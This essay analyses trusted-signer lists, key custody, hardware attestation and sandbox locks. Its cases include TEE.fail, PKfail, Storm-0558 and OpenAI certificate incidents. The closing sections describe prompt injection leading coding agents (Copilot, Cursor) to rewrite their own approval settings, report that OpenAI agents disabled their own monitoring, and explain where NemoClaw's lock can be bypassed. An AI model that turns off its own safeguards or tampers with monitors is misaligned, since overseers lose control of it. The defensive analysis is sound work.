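Apple assumes that a capable attacker might still take over a few servers, so it makes targeting one person difficult. The load balancer can't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. If there were 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for ten of them, one compromised server could read about 1% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. To get a particular user's data, an attacker would need to compromise much of the system, which outsiders would be more likely to notice.

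Apple can still approve a bad release, but it has to list the release before any phone will use it. Outside researchers can then examine the software, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools and rewards available to them. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the software, so a bad release could handle requests for weeks before outsiders could inspect it.

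The measurements also can't show that Apple issues certificates only to genuine, unmodified servers. Apple relies on inspection for this, taking detailed images of the components during manufacture and rechecking each server on arrival, with an outside observer watching. Apple's *SOC 3* (2025) contains a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's statement about its controls over this process for the year to July 2025. Users have to trust these people much as they would any other auditor.

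Genuine software can also have flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records one in PCC's server software that could have let an attacker with a privileged position on the network obtain sensitive information. Until Apple fixed it, a phone would have found the affected release in the log and accepted it. But the log lets everyone see when the servers have moved to the corrected version.

### Other private AI services

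Most comparable services run on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that can also produce attestations. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. A cloud provider can run the machine without seeing what it computes.

Microsoft's Azure cloud offers one such service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as a language model inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TEE technology, TDX. Microsoft publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), and customers can verify the service against it. Including the system prompt helps because an operator can change a model's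 behaviour considerably without touching its weights. But such a policy is another list of what to trust, and a customer who wants to know what it contained last week needs a history that the operator can't rewrite.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that each attestation cover hashes of the model, the serving code, the sampling settings and the rules that filter or steer the output. The operator would sign every later change to those rules and record it in a tamper-evident log. The same attestation could also include a hash of the trusted-signer list, with almost no extra overhead.

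Few customers can ask for any of this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed four large AI vendors, found in September that Google and Amazon sell the underlying protected machines but don't offer attested inference through their main AI services, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. It concluded that the gap is mainly one of integration and that vendors could close it within two or three years if a regulator required it. The hardware is spreading. In November, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on the first version of Google's own AI chip to support confidential computing.

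### What outsiders can notice

Suppose the model server measures its signer list at startup, clients check the measurement before sending data, and the server accepts only models whose signatures are in a public log.

| Attacker | What the attacker does | What outsiders can notice |
|---|---|---|
| File writer | Adds K2 to the stored list | A changed measurement after the next restart |
| Administrator | Adds K2 by the official route and restarts | A changed measurement |
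| In-process attacker | Changes the list in memory | Nothing, because the measurement dates from startup |
| System attacker | Replaces the verifier on disk | A changed measurement after the next restart, if the startup chain covers the verifier |
| Physical attacker | Steals the chip's attestation key | Nothing, because the attacker can sign false measurements |
| Key holder | Signs altered weights with K1 | An entry in the signature log that the supplier didn't make |

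A lock does the least against an administrator or a key holder, so publishing changes adds the most there. Against an attacker inside the server process, a lock does the most and publishing adds the least, because the server will keep reporting its earlier measurement of the list even if the list in memory has since changed. The server could measure the list again at intervals, but the attacker can interfere with that too. A lock that the attacker can't bypass stops the list from changing, so the earlier measurement stays accurate.

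Model weights have the same problem. Servers usually check a model's hash on the main processor and then copy the model to a graphics chip, and an attacker can alter the model between those two steps. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the graphics chip itself. Hardware attestation of the result, which they list as a future capability, depends on an Intel technology that extends TDX's protection from the processor to attached accelerators.

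Detecting a bad list doesn't repair it. A client that sees the wrong value can withhold its data, but K2 stays on the server until the operator removes it. If the operator added K2 deliberately, withholding data may be all the client can do. Many model servers serve only their own company, so no outside party checks the value unless the company sets up a separate machine to do so.

### TEE.fail and stolen attestation keys

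In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could steal the keys behind its attestations. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the attack. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and watched the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same location always looks the same, and these patterns were enough to reveal secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

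The researchers took keys from Intel machines that were fully up to date and that Intel's own checks rated as trusted. With these keys, they could sign false attestations for unprotected machines. They also presented an Nvidia graphics chip attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran AI programs outside any protected environment while making them appear to be inside one. On AMD's processors, they extracted a signing key from a program in a protected virtual machine.

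An attacker who steals an attestation key, rather than a key on the signer list, can report L = {K1} from a server that also trusts K2. The client's check works as designed but still accepts the false report, because the signature traces back to a chip maker on the client's own list of trusted signers.

Intel and AMD both replied that the attack falls outside what their products promise. Intel left its earlier position on physical attacks unchanged (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD announced that it planned no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Wombatech (2025) quotes Nvidia's broader claim that its technology protects even against people with physical access to the servers. Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the machine's operator, who has that access.

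The practical risk depends on who holds the machine. For customers of a large cloud provider, the risk comes mainly from its staff and supply chain. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. The risk is much greater on networks that let anyone join with their own server and accept a valid attestation as sufficient proof of good conduct. Several of the systems the researchers broke were of this kind.

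No software update will fix the flaw in existing processors. Intel has indicated that it can't change their memory encryption that way. In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a different flaw that also requires physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* excludes that flaw too from what the company promises to protect against. When vendors can issue a fix, attestation helps spread it. After Google researchers found that an attacker could load malicious low-level code into AMD processors, AMD arranged for protected virtual machines to check by attestation that the fix was in place.

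Defenders have mostly responded by checking where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) ties a virtual machine's attestation to a known data centre, so a key taken from a server elsewhere is no longer enough. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of individually approved processors. Such a list is itself a trusted-signer list, with one entry per chip.

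Apple went further when it extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on machines with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, June 2026) describes Apple's append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation must also rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A thief with one vendor's key would still need another's, much as with threshold signing. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

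This is the most thorough published answer to attacks like TEE.fail, but it is new. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the service as a preview, with an updated security guide due later in the year.

If the operator is the suspected attacker, the hardware also needs physical protection. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider AI developers who must prove to rival countries how they use their chips. They propose sealing the chips in an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. This is enough to prove past use, because inspectors would notice if someone had opened many devices. For promises about future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip permanently before an intruder could extract its keys.

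## The case that protecting signing keys matters more than the lock

A verifier with a locked list accepts anything signed with a trusted key, which usually belongs to the supplier. If a thief has copied the key, the verifier also accepts the thief's files, and the lock keeps the stolen key on the list until somebody restarts the server. Security engineers who argue from this point would work on key custody first (how signers generate, store, use, replace and withdraw their private keys) and add the lock later, if at all.

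### The model server after K1 leaks

Suppose the operator has locked the list at {K1} and a thief has copied K1's private key from the supplier. The thief alters the weights, hashes the files, writes a manifest and signs it with the stolen key. The server finds K1 on its list, verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes and confirms that they match. The read-back at startup also succeeded, because the server holds the list its operator chose, and customers would see that same list in an attestation.

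The thief also has to put the files where the server will load them, but so does an attacker who adds K2 to the list. The two attacks therefore differ only in how they get past the signer lookup.

When the supplier discovers the theft, it signs its models again with a new key, K3, and tells its customers to stop trusting K1. If the list is locked, an operator has to restart every server to remove K1. If the operator has 10,000 servers that each need 15 minutes to restart and reload a large model, restarting 200 at a time takes 50 rounds, or 12.5 hours. Larger rounds shorten the wait but take more servers out of service at once.

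| Servers restarted at a time | Share of capacity out of service | Time until every server has dropped K1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 12.5 hours |
| 500 | 5% | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 2,500 | 25% | 1 hour |

If the servers could delete a key while running, the operator could remove K1 from all of them in the time it takes to send out a small file. But deleting K1 doesn't unload a bad model that a server has already accepted, so the operator would still want to restart some servers. The operator can also block every server from loading anything new until it restarts, which prevents further bad loads without changing the list.

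### Keys fixed in fuses

When the trusted key is fixed in fuses, a machine can keep trusting it for life, even after the key is stolen. Boot Guard, Intel's check on the firmware that starts a computer, relies on a hash that the manufacturer burns into the hardware. In April 2023, the ransomware group Money Message attacked the computer maker MSI and released 1.5 terabytes of its data. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, counted four private Boot Guard keys in the leaked data, affecting 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images, affecting 57 products.

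Similar leaks happened before and after. In October 2022, somebody uploaded firmware source code to GitHub along with five Boot Guard keys and one other signing key. Together, the keys affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In early 2025, researchers found two more Boot Guard keys inside a firmware update for Clevo computers and matched them to 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

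Matrosov and Pagani found that manufacturers were still releasing firmware under leaked keys in 2025, because they can't easily change the hash in machines they have already sold. Those machines would reject an update signed with a new key, so the manufacturers have to keep using the leaked one. A thief who has that key still needs a way to install altered firmware, but the signature check won't block it.

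Chips with spare keys can recover from a limited number of thefts. CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra four fuse bits for revoking the vendor's conventional keys, so a vendor can revoke three keys and still sign firmware with the last. If the vendor replaces its key every two years as a precaution, the four keys last eight years if none is stolen. In the layout that Microchip describes, only the startup code can write to the revocation table. This keeps ordinary software from using up the spares, but a revocation has to wait for a restart.

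### Test keys in commercial firmware

In July 2024, the firmware security company Binarly disclosed a flaw it called PKfail. Many computers had shipped with a test key as their trust root, which made the root unsafe even without a break-in.

The flaw affects Secure Boot, which decides what code may run before a computer's operating system starts. Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* explains the layers of its trusted-signer list. The platform key is at the top, and below it a key exchange key controls two databases, one of signatures and certificates that the machine accepts and one of those it rejects. AMI, which supplies firmware code to many manufacturers, included default platform keys for testing, and some manufacturers never replaced them. The test keys had names such as "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", but the firmware had no rule that acted on a key's name. The private half of one of these keys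 leaked in 2023.

Candid.Technology reported that Binarly's first scan found 22 untrusted keys on almost 900 devices, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024. Phoenix Technologies, another firmware supplier, said in CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) that every independent firmware vendor had at some time worked with a partner that failed to replace test keys.

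CERT/CC explains that the holder of a platform key can use it to enrol a new key exchange key. A thief who steals the platform key can then use the new key exchange key to add their own signer to the accepted database. The thief has then carried out a substitution attack through the official process.

Binarly also set up a free service for checking firmware. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported that 791 of 10,095 uploaded images, or 7.8%, contained an untrusted platform key. They came from machines including medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. The owners chose what to upload, so the percentage may not hold for computers in general.

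Matrosov and Pagani found that the share of affected devices fell sharply after PKfail was disclosed, and by May 2025 they had seen no affected device released that year. Manufacturers could fix PKfail because a firmware update can replace the platform key, whereas MSI cannot change the hashes in its fuses. This contrast is good evidence for leaving some way to change a root. The drop probably overstates the improvement among computers in use, though, since a machine whose owner never installs the update keeps its test key.

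### Storm-0558 and the 2016 key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had one of the private keys that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, so it could create a token for almost any mailbox. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable, and described the lapses that led to it.

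Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced keys of this type by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure. It had no alarm for old keys, so this one was still valid two years later.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and enterprise keys through one shared service but had not properly updated the software libraries to tell them apart, so some enterprise applications accepted both. The list of trusted signers was correct, but the software did not enforce what each signer was for, so locking the list would have left the mistake in place.

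Microsoft did not notice the forged tokens. The US State Department detected unusual access to its mail on 15 June. The next day it also saw warnings from an alert it had written for a log available only with a premium Microsoft licence, and it contacted Microsoft. Storm-0558 had been reading mail since about 15 May, and Microsoft invalidated the key 40 days later, on 24 June. Waiting another 12.5 hours for restarts would have lengthened that period by about 1%. The case strongly supports replacing keys on schedule and watching for misuse, but it is weak evidence that restart delays matter.

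Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and at first said the key had probably escaped in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. It later found no dump containing the key, and it had no logs that could show how the group got it. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised the company for leaving the mistaken account uncorrected for six months.

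Microsoft (2025) reported that it had since moved the token-signing keys for its consumer and enterprise login services into hardware protection with automatic replacement, and the consumer signing service into virtual machines protected by trusted execution environments. By November 2025, it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign for its enterprise service to the same kind of virtual machine. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes a further hardware module for protecting keys in cloud and AI workloads. These are the company's own accounts, but they match what the panel asked for.

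Companies that run their own identity servers face the same risk on a smaller scale. Mathew (2026), in *The 'Ghost' in the Database*, describes an authorised test attack by the security company Mandiant. The testers had full control of a client's identity server, recovered its signing key, and used it to sign in to the client's Microsoft cloud as a top administrator. The login looked ordinary in the cloud's logs, so defenders could spot the forgery only by comparing those logs with the identity server's record of the tokens it had issued. Mathew advises companies to treat the signing key as stolen whenever an intruder has had that level of control.

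### Signing certificates at an AI company

OpenAI had to replace signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. It uses these certificates to sign applications, such as the ChatGPT desktop program, not model weights.

On 31 March, an attacker published a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated job for signing the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. The job had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI concluded from the order of events in the job that the malicious code had probably not taken the certificate, but replaced the certificate anyway. The job specified one of its components by a movable label instead of the hash of an exact version, and had no rule against using brand-new packages.

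In the second incident, another poisoned library, TanStack, infected two OpenAI employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from source code repositories those employees could access, which held signing certificates for the company's products. OpenAI was still rolling out the protections it had chosen after the Axios incident, and the two computers didn't have them yet. OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates in either incident.

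Both times, OpenAI waited about a month after its announcement before fully revoking the old certificate, because revocation would stop Macs from installing applications signed with it or opening them for the first time. The delay was acceptable because Apple separately approves Mac software, a process called notarisation, and OpenAI had Apple refuse new approvals under the old certificate. A forged application would therefore fail Apple's check by default, although a user could override the warning.

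A model server that trusts only one key, K1, has no second check of this kind. If K1 were stolen, the operator would have to either refuse every genuine model signed with it or accept the thief's models too until the supplier had re-signed everything. If that took a month, the wait would be far longer than 12.5 hours of restarts.

### How companies handle keys

For *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched public GitHub repositories every month from April 2023 to August 2024. They collected 56,510 keystores, the files in which Android developers keep signing keys, and found 5,673 that anyone could open with a password from the same repository. They compared the certificates with those of more than 4,000 apps. Twenty-six certificates matched 278 apps, of which 252 came preinstalled on devices from seven manufacturers.

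Most of the exposed keys matched nothing in the sample, and many probably belong to abandoned or practice projects. The few that did match could be used to do great harm. On a test device, the researchers replaced a genuine app with a forged one. They also found an exposed key for a dashboard system that owners have installed in more than 1,100 vehicle models. Android accepts an update only from the original signer, and Google recommends that keys stay valid for at least 25 years, so these developers can't easily switch to a new key.

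*An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 security practitioners from 13 organisations about how they use signing. Key management was the problem they raised most often. All 18 said their teams signed finished products, but only two described checking signatures from the build before deployment, and three described checking signatures on outside components. One said of colleagues' code contributions, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen."

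The researchers interviewed mostly specialists they reached through a conference committee and professional contacts, so ordinary companies may well do worse. Neither a locked list nor a well-guarded key has any effect if nobody checks signatures.

Much of the difficulty comes from work other than signing files. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) lists the chores that long-lived keys create, such as backing up, replacing and revoking the keys and publishing their public halves. For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Kalu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 industry experts about Sigstore, which uses short-lived certificates to automate many of these chores.

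### Remedies and what they leave open

A hardware security module (HSM) stores a private key and signs data on request without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the computer that uses the module cannot copy the key, but can still request signatures. In the Axios incident, the malicious code was running inside the signing job. An HSM could have kept the key out of its reach, but might not have stopped it from getting a bad application signed. The owner would at least know that the intruder could not forge more signatures after losing access, and could use a log of requests to identify which signatures to distrust.

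A supplier that releases a few models a month could go further and keep K1 offline. The manifest is small, so a person can carry its hash to a computer with no network connection and bring back the signature. This makes remote theft very hard, but it doesn't help if the manifest is already wrong when it arrives. At SolarWinds, intruders tampered with the software before release, so the company's signature gave no protection.

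Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen copy is useful. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested automatic replacement, for example every month, which would have made a key from 2016 useless long before 2023. A locked list makes frequent replacement harder. If each replacement takes 12.5 hours of rolling restarts, monthly replacement takes 150 hours a year, unless the operator can combine it with restarts for other updates. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys when the procedure caused trouble, and an operator with a locked list would have a similar reason to put replacements off. I think this is a more serious drawback of the lock than the delay after a theft.

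Keyless signing avoids the clash, because the list names an identity while the keys behind it change constantly. A thief then targets the identity instead. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* that a group called TeamPCP hijacked the tokens that automated build jobs on GitHub use to prove who they are, and distributed 84 malicious packages. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* adds that the malware could reportedly produce valid statements about how the packages had been built. A post on the blog Adventures in Nodeland argues that signing tied to the maintainer's identity would also have confirmed the malicious Axios release as genuine, because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's logged-in session.

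Using separate keys for separate purposes reduces what an attacker can do with one stolen key, but only if the verifier enforces those purposes, which Microsoft's libraries did not do. The number of keys is a tradeoff. Matrosov and Pagani found six platform keys across all of Acer's firmware and 154 across Lenovo's. Acer has fewer keys to guard, but a leaked Lenovo key would affect a smaller share of Lenovo's devices.

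Two-person approval prevents an attacker from getting a file signed with just one stolen laptop or password. But approvers can't tell a good model from a bad one by looking at its hash. The second approver therefore adds protection only if they get the expected hash independently, for instance from a record the training system made before anyone could alter the weights.

### A revocation list that can only grow

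An operator can keep the lock and still drop a stolen key quickly by adding a second list, R, of revoked keys. The trusted-signer list, L, stays locked after startup, while R accepts additions but never deletions. The server trusts a key only if it is in L and not in R. The set of trusted keys can therefore only shrink while the server runs, so no change to R can make the server accept K2.

If 10,000 servers each fetch R once a minute, the operator can stop nearly all of them from accepting K1 within about a minute. Each server should then check which key signed the model it is running, and unload the model if that key is in R.

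An attacker who can write to R can still cause an outage by revoking K1. The server should therefore require each addition to R to be signed with a revocation key that can't authorize anything else. Someone who steals that key can, at worst, stop the servers from loading models.

R needs the same defences against freezing and rollback as a replaceable root. The server should refuse to load models when its copy of R is too old, and should keep R, or at least its latest version number, in protected storage.

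Distribution can fail without any attacker, as it did with Secure Boot's database of rejected files. Matrosov and Pagani found that the copy on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind the standard, lacked some entries that were in Microsoft's copy. Manufacturers that used the forum's version left their devices open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months. When a list only grows, the remedy is simple. A machine can fetch several properly signed copies and reject everything that appears in any of them.

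Revoking K1 also makes servers reject the supplier's genuine older models. A server could keep accepting signatures from before the theft if a trusted log recorded when each was made, but someone would have to know when the theft happened. Microsoft never established when Storm-0558 obtained its key, so it could not have chosen a safe cut-off.

### Whether attackers take the key or change the list

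No published count compares key theft with tampering with the list of trusted signers. Kalu and colleagues cite research finding that roughly a quarter of publicly reported attacks from 2010 to 2021 exploited missing or faulty signing. The leading methods included self-signed code, broken signature systems and stolen certificates, but those categories don't distinguish stolen keys from altered lists.

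Criminals can also get signed malware accepted without doing either, by obtaining their own certificate from a public certificate authority. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) examined certificates that had signed malware in 2017. Theft is about equally likely at any point in a certificate's life, so only about one in twelve stolen one-year certificates should see their first abuse in the first month. The paper found too much early abuse for theft to explain most of it, and concluded that criminals had probably obtained many of the certificates to sign malware. This method works against a verifier that trusts every customer of a public certificate authority, but not against a server that trusts only K1.

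Cases in this field involve exposed keys far more often than altered lists. That is weak evidence about what attackers prefer, because in most of the exposed-key cases outsiders could have obtained a key, but there is no record that anyone used it. Researchers can also find leaked keys by searching public repositories and firmware but can't inspect the trusted-signer lists inside private companies, which makes theft look more common than it is.

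Reports are also biased in the opposite direction, toward undercounting stolen keys. An attacker who adds a key leaves an entry that an investigator can find, but one who copies a key may leave no trace, because the signatures look genuine and the owner still has the key. Attackers who gave up because a list was locked or a key was in hardware don't appear in reports at all.

Stealing a signing key and changing the list of trusted signers often require the same access. The SolarWinds intruders did both, and an attacker who controls an identity server can probably choose between them. Storm-0501 added its own domain once it had administrator rights. Changing the list may be easier for an intruder who already has such rights, since it requires no search for a key and works even when the key is in an HSM. A leaked key is more attractive to an attacker outside the operator's systems, because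 it can work against every customer of the same supplier.

### Why good custody still needs a protected list

Supporters of the lock reply that even perfect protection of the supplier's key, K1, doesn't stop an attacker from adding another key, K2, to the list of trusted signers. The supplier can keep K1 offline in hardware and require two people to approve each signature, but an attacker who can write files on the customer's server can still get altered weights accepted by adding one line to the list. Better protection of K1 may even make this more likely, since an attacker who can't steal the key has more reason to tamper with the list.

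Whether protecting keys or locking the list helps more depends on how likely each attack is. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful key theft is 0.10, the chance of a successful substitution is 0.01, and the two are independent. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.11. A perfect lock would lower it only to 0.10, while halving the risk of theft would lower it to about 0.06. If the two chances were reversed, the lock would lower the total to 0.01, while halving the risk of theft would leave it at about 0.10. Operators can't tell from incident reports which case applies to them, so each has to judge from its own systems.

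A company that buys models can't decide where its supplier keeps K1, but it can lock its own list, keep it short and prepare to revoke K1 quickly. Telling that company to fix custody before adding a lock would leave it with little to do except question its supplier.

Six of the practitioners whom Kalu and colleagues interviewed said their organisations reviewed outside components and then signed them internally. If a model operator works this way, its servers need to trust only the operator's own key, and a theft of that key exposes every server. An operator whose key sits in a source repository or on a build server should move it into hardware before working on a lock. Once the key is in hardware and using it requires a second person, an unprotected list of trusted signers is probably the easier target, and a startup lock takes little work to add.

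## Whether a lock holds against an AI agent on the same machine

A startup lock is harder to enforce when an AI agent runs on the same machine as the list. A coding agent writes files and runs commands, usually under the account of the person who started it. The settings that restrain it, such as which tools it may use and when it must ask permission, are often in files that the same account can write. An attacker can reach those settings through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, source file or tool response that the agent will read. The agent already has the access of a file writer on the ladder of attackers, without anyone having to break in.

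Supporters of the lock regard an AI agent on the same machine as the best reason to have one. They argue that an operator can't stop the agent from writing files without making it useless, so the settings have to be unwritable. Sceptics answer that an agent with a command line will find a way around the lock, and that an operator should put the effort into recording changes or keeping valuable keys elsewhere. Experience with products that have faced the problem partly supports each side.

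### Agents that could change their own permissions

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had the simplest version of the flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2025-53773. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security researcher's blog, explains that Copilot could write files in the open project without asking the user, and that the edits were saved to disk immediately. A settings file in the same project could hold an experimental option that turned off all confirmation requests. The design error was that Copilot could change the setting that controlled its own approvals, so an attacker who got instructions in front of it could make it run commands without asking the user.

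The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue, and the August security update fixed it. At least two other researchers had found it independently, so it can't have been very hard to spot.

Microsoft then had to fix its guard on sensitive settings files. In November, *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (connor4312, 2025), an advisory by a Copilot maintainer, disclosed that an agent under prompt injection could get past the guard. The fix was to treat newly created files the same way as modified ones. The maintainer published a second advisory under the same title that day, for which the fix was to validate the file paths that the agent gave to its editing tools. A guard inside the application has to recognise every way of reaching a protected file, but if another account owns the file, the operating system checks permission each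 time the agent tries to open it for writing, whichever tool or path it uses.

Embrace The Red also pointed out that developers often run several agents in one project, and that one agent can rewrite another's settings to allow more commands or add tool servers. A guard that protects only Copilot's files would not prevent this.

Cursor, an AI code editor, had a different flaw, CVE-2025-54136. It asked the user to approve each tool server once, then tied that approval to the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that if somebody changed the command behind an approved name, Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Anyone who could write to a shared code repository could make the change. According to the vulnerability record from GCVE (2025), so could anyone able to edit the file holding the command on the user's own machine, which a local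 agent can usually do.

Cursor's developers learned of the flaw on 16 July 2025 and released version 1.3 on 29 July. Charikov and colleagues tested it and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. The fix resembles switching from trusting a file's name to trusting its hash. But it still leaves the decision to a user, who may approve the second request as casually as the first, whereas a lock would have refused the change.

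Such changes don't require an attacker. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during routine tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### How NemoClaw seals an agent's settings

NVIDIA's NemoClaw has the best-documented lock of this kind. NemoClaw runs AI agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes inside a sandbox, a container with restricted access to files, programs and the network. The operator controls the sandbox from the host, the machine that runs the container. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* explains that the operator can change the network rules and the choice of AI model while the sandbox runs, but has to create a new sandbox to change the limits on processes or the kernel's rules for file access.

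NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base for Lifecycle and Shields Control* lists the parts the lock relies on. NemoClaw trusts the operator, its own command-line program on the host, the software that runs the container, and the fixed contents of the container image. It does not trust the agent, any setting or environment variable the agent can change, status files written under the agent's account, or anything that arrives over the network.

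According to NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, the agent's account owns the configuration directory by default, so that the agent can install skills and manage its own settings. The page warns that the agent could use this access to send its requests to an attacker's AI model. NVIDIA recommends locking the directory after setup for always-on assistants that handle sensitive work, and leaving it writable for development. Its promotional page *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* calls the directory immutable and hash-verified, which is true only after an operator has locked it.

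The operator locks the sandbox with a command on the host called "shields up". Leaving out changes to network policy, it works like this:

1. The host program makes sure that no other change to the same sandbox is in progress.
2. It gives the main configuration file to the root account and removes everyone's permission to write to it.
3. It does much the same for the directories that hold plugins, skills, scheduled jobs and the agent's memory, and removes links that could lead outside them.
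4. It replaces each protected file in those directories with a fresh copy. A program that opened the old file for writing before the lock can now change only the discarded version.
5. It checks the result, and only then records the sandbox as locked.

The fourth step stops an agent that already had the file open from writing to it after the lock. Changing the permissions alone would not do this, because Linux checks them only when a program opens a file.

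The check in the last step covers each file's owner and permissions, the directory layout, and the immutable flag, which on Linux stops even root from changing a file until root removes the flag. It also compares the files' contents with hashes stored on the host. If someone with root access unlocked a file, rewrote it and restored the old permissions, the changed hash would still reveal the edit.

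NVIDIA added some of these checks only recently. In May, a contributor, laitingsheng (2026), changed the status command to compare the actual files with NemoClaw's recorded locked state. Before that change, an operator who tried to relock a sandbox after somebody had loosened its permissions was told that lockdown was already active. A signer list could easily have the same bug if the server reported a "locked" flag without checking the list.

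A hash can't reliably reveal an agent's edits to a file if the agent can also update the hash to match. NemoClaw's image includes a hash of the main configuration file, but the agent's account owns both while the sandbox is unlocked, so NemoClaw doesn't rely on the hash in that state. Once root owns the hash and nobody else can write to it, NemoClaw won't start if the file doesn't match.

NemoClaw takes the hashes on the host when the operator locks the sandbox, so the operator can use them to check whether the files have changed since then, but not whether they were right to begin with. If an agent altered its settings while the sandbox was unlocked, "shields up" would seal the altered version, just as a startup lock preserves a wrong key. For older sandboxes with no stored hashes, NVIDIA advises rebuilding before trusting a new seal. An operator would be wise to do the same with any sandbox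 in which an agent has already worked.

### Refusing when the evidence is unclear

NemoClaw sometimes has to restart the gateway, the program that links the agent to its AI models and message channels, and it must identify the right process to do so. Linux reuses process numbers, so the gateway's old number may now belong to a process the agent started. NemoClaw therefore also checks when the process started, which process started it, which account it runs under and which program it is, because no single check is enough.

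NemoClaw also applies its rule of stopping on a failed or ambiguous proof to the lock. The container image holds a plan of which paths to lock, and NemoClaw refuses to lock anything if that plan differs from the agent's current description. Refusing needn't cause an outage. According to NVIDIA's *Understand Runtime Changes*, when the checks before a restart find an invalid configuration or an unexpected hash, NemoClaw cancels the restart and the old gateway keeps running. A model server with a suspect signer list could likewise skip the restart and keep the list it already has in memory.

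Only the host can lock or unlock the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability* describes the unlock command, which takes an optional time limit and a reason for the audit log. The sandbox stays unlocked until somebody locks it again or, if a time limit was set, until a timer on the host restores the lock. A reboot can stop the timer, in which case the status command shows the problem the next time somebody runs it.

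By default, unlocking the settings also switches the sandbox to a permissive network policy. An agent already under an attacker's control could then both change the settings and connect more freely to outside systems. The operator can choose a stricter policy for the unlocked period, and has little reason not to when only editing a file.

### Where NemoClaw's protection stops

NVIDIA does not promise to protect against root access to the host, but for an agent the more important limit concerns user accounts inside the sandbox. In one arrangement, the supervisor that manages the gateway runs as root, and the gateway and the agent each have their own account. In the other, managed by OpenShell (NVIDIA's underlying sandbox software), all three run under the same account.

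NVIDIA concedes that, with a shared account, NemoClaw can prevent accidents but can't prove who did something if the agent is malicious. Linux generally lets a process stop another process running under the same account and, depending on the machine's settings, may let it read or change that process's memory. The agent can't edit the sealed files, because they still belong to root, but it may be able to interfere with the running program that has read them.

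A verifier that ran under the agent's account would be exposed in the same way, even if root owned the signer list file. The agent might change the list's copy in memory, or stop the verifier and start a version that accepts anything. NVIDIA plans to stop using the shared account once OpenShell offers a root-owned supervisor or a separate account for the gateway.

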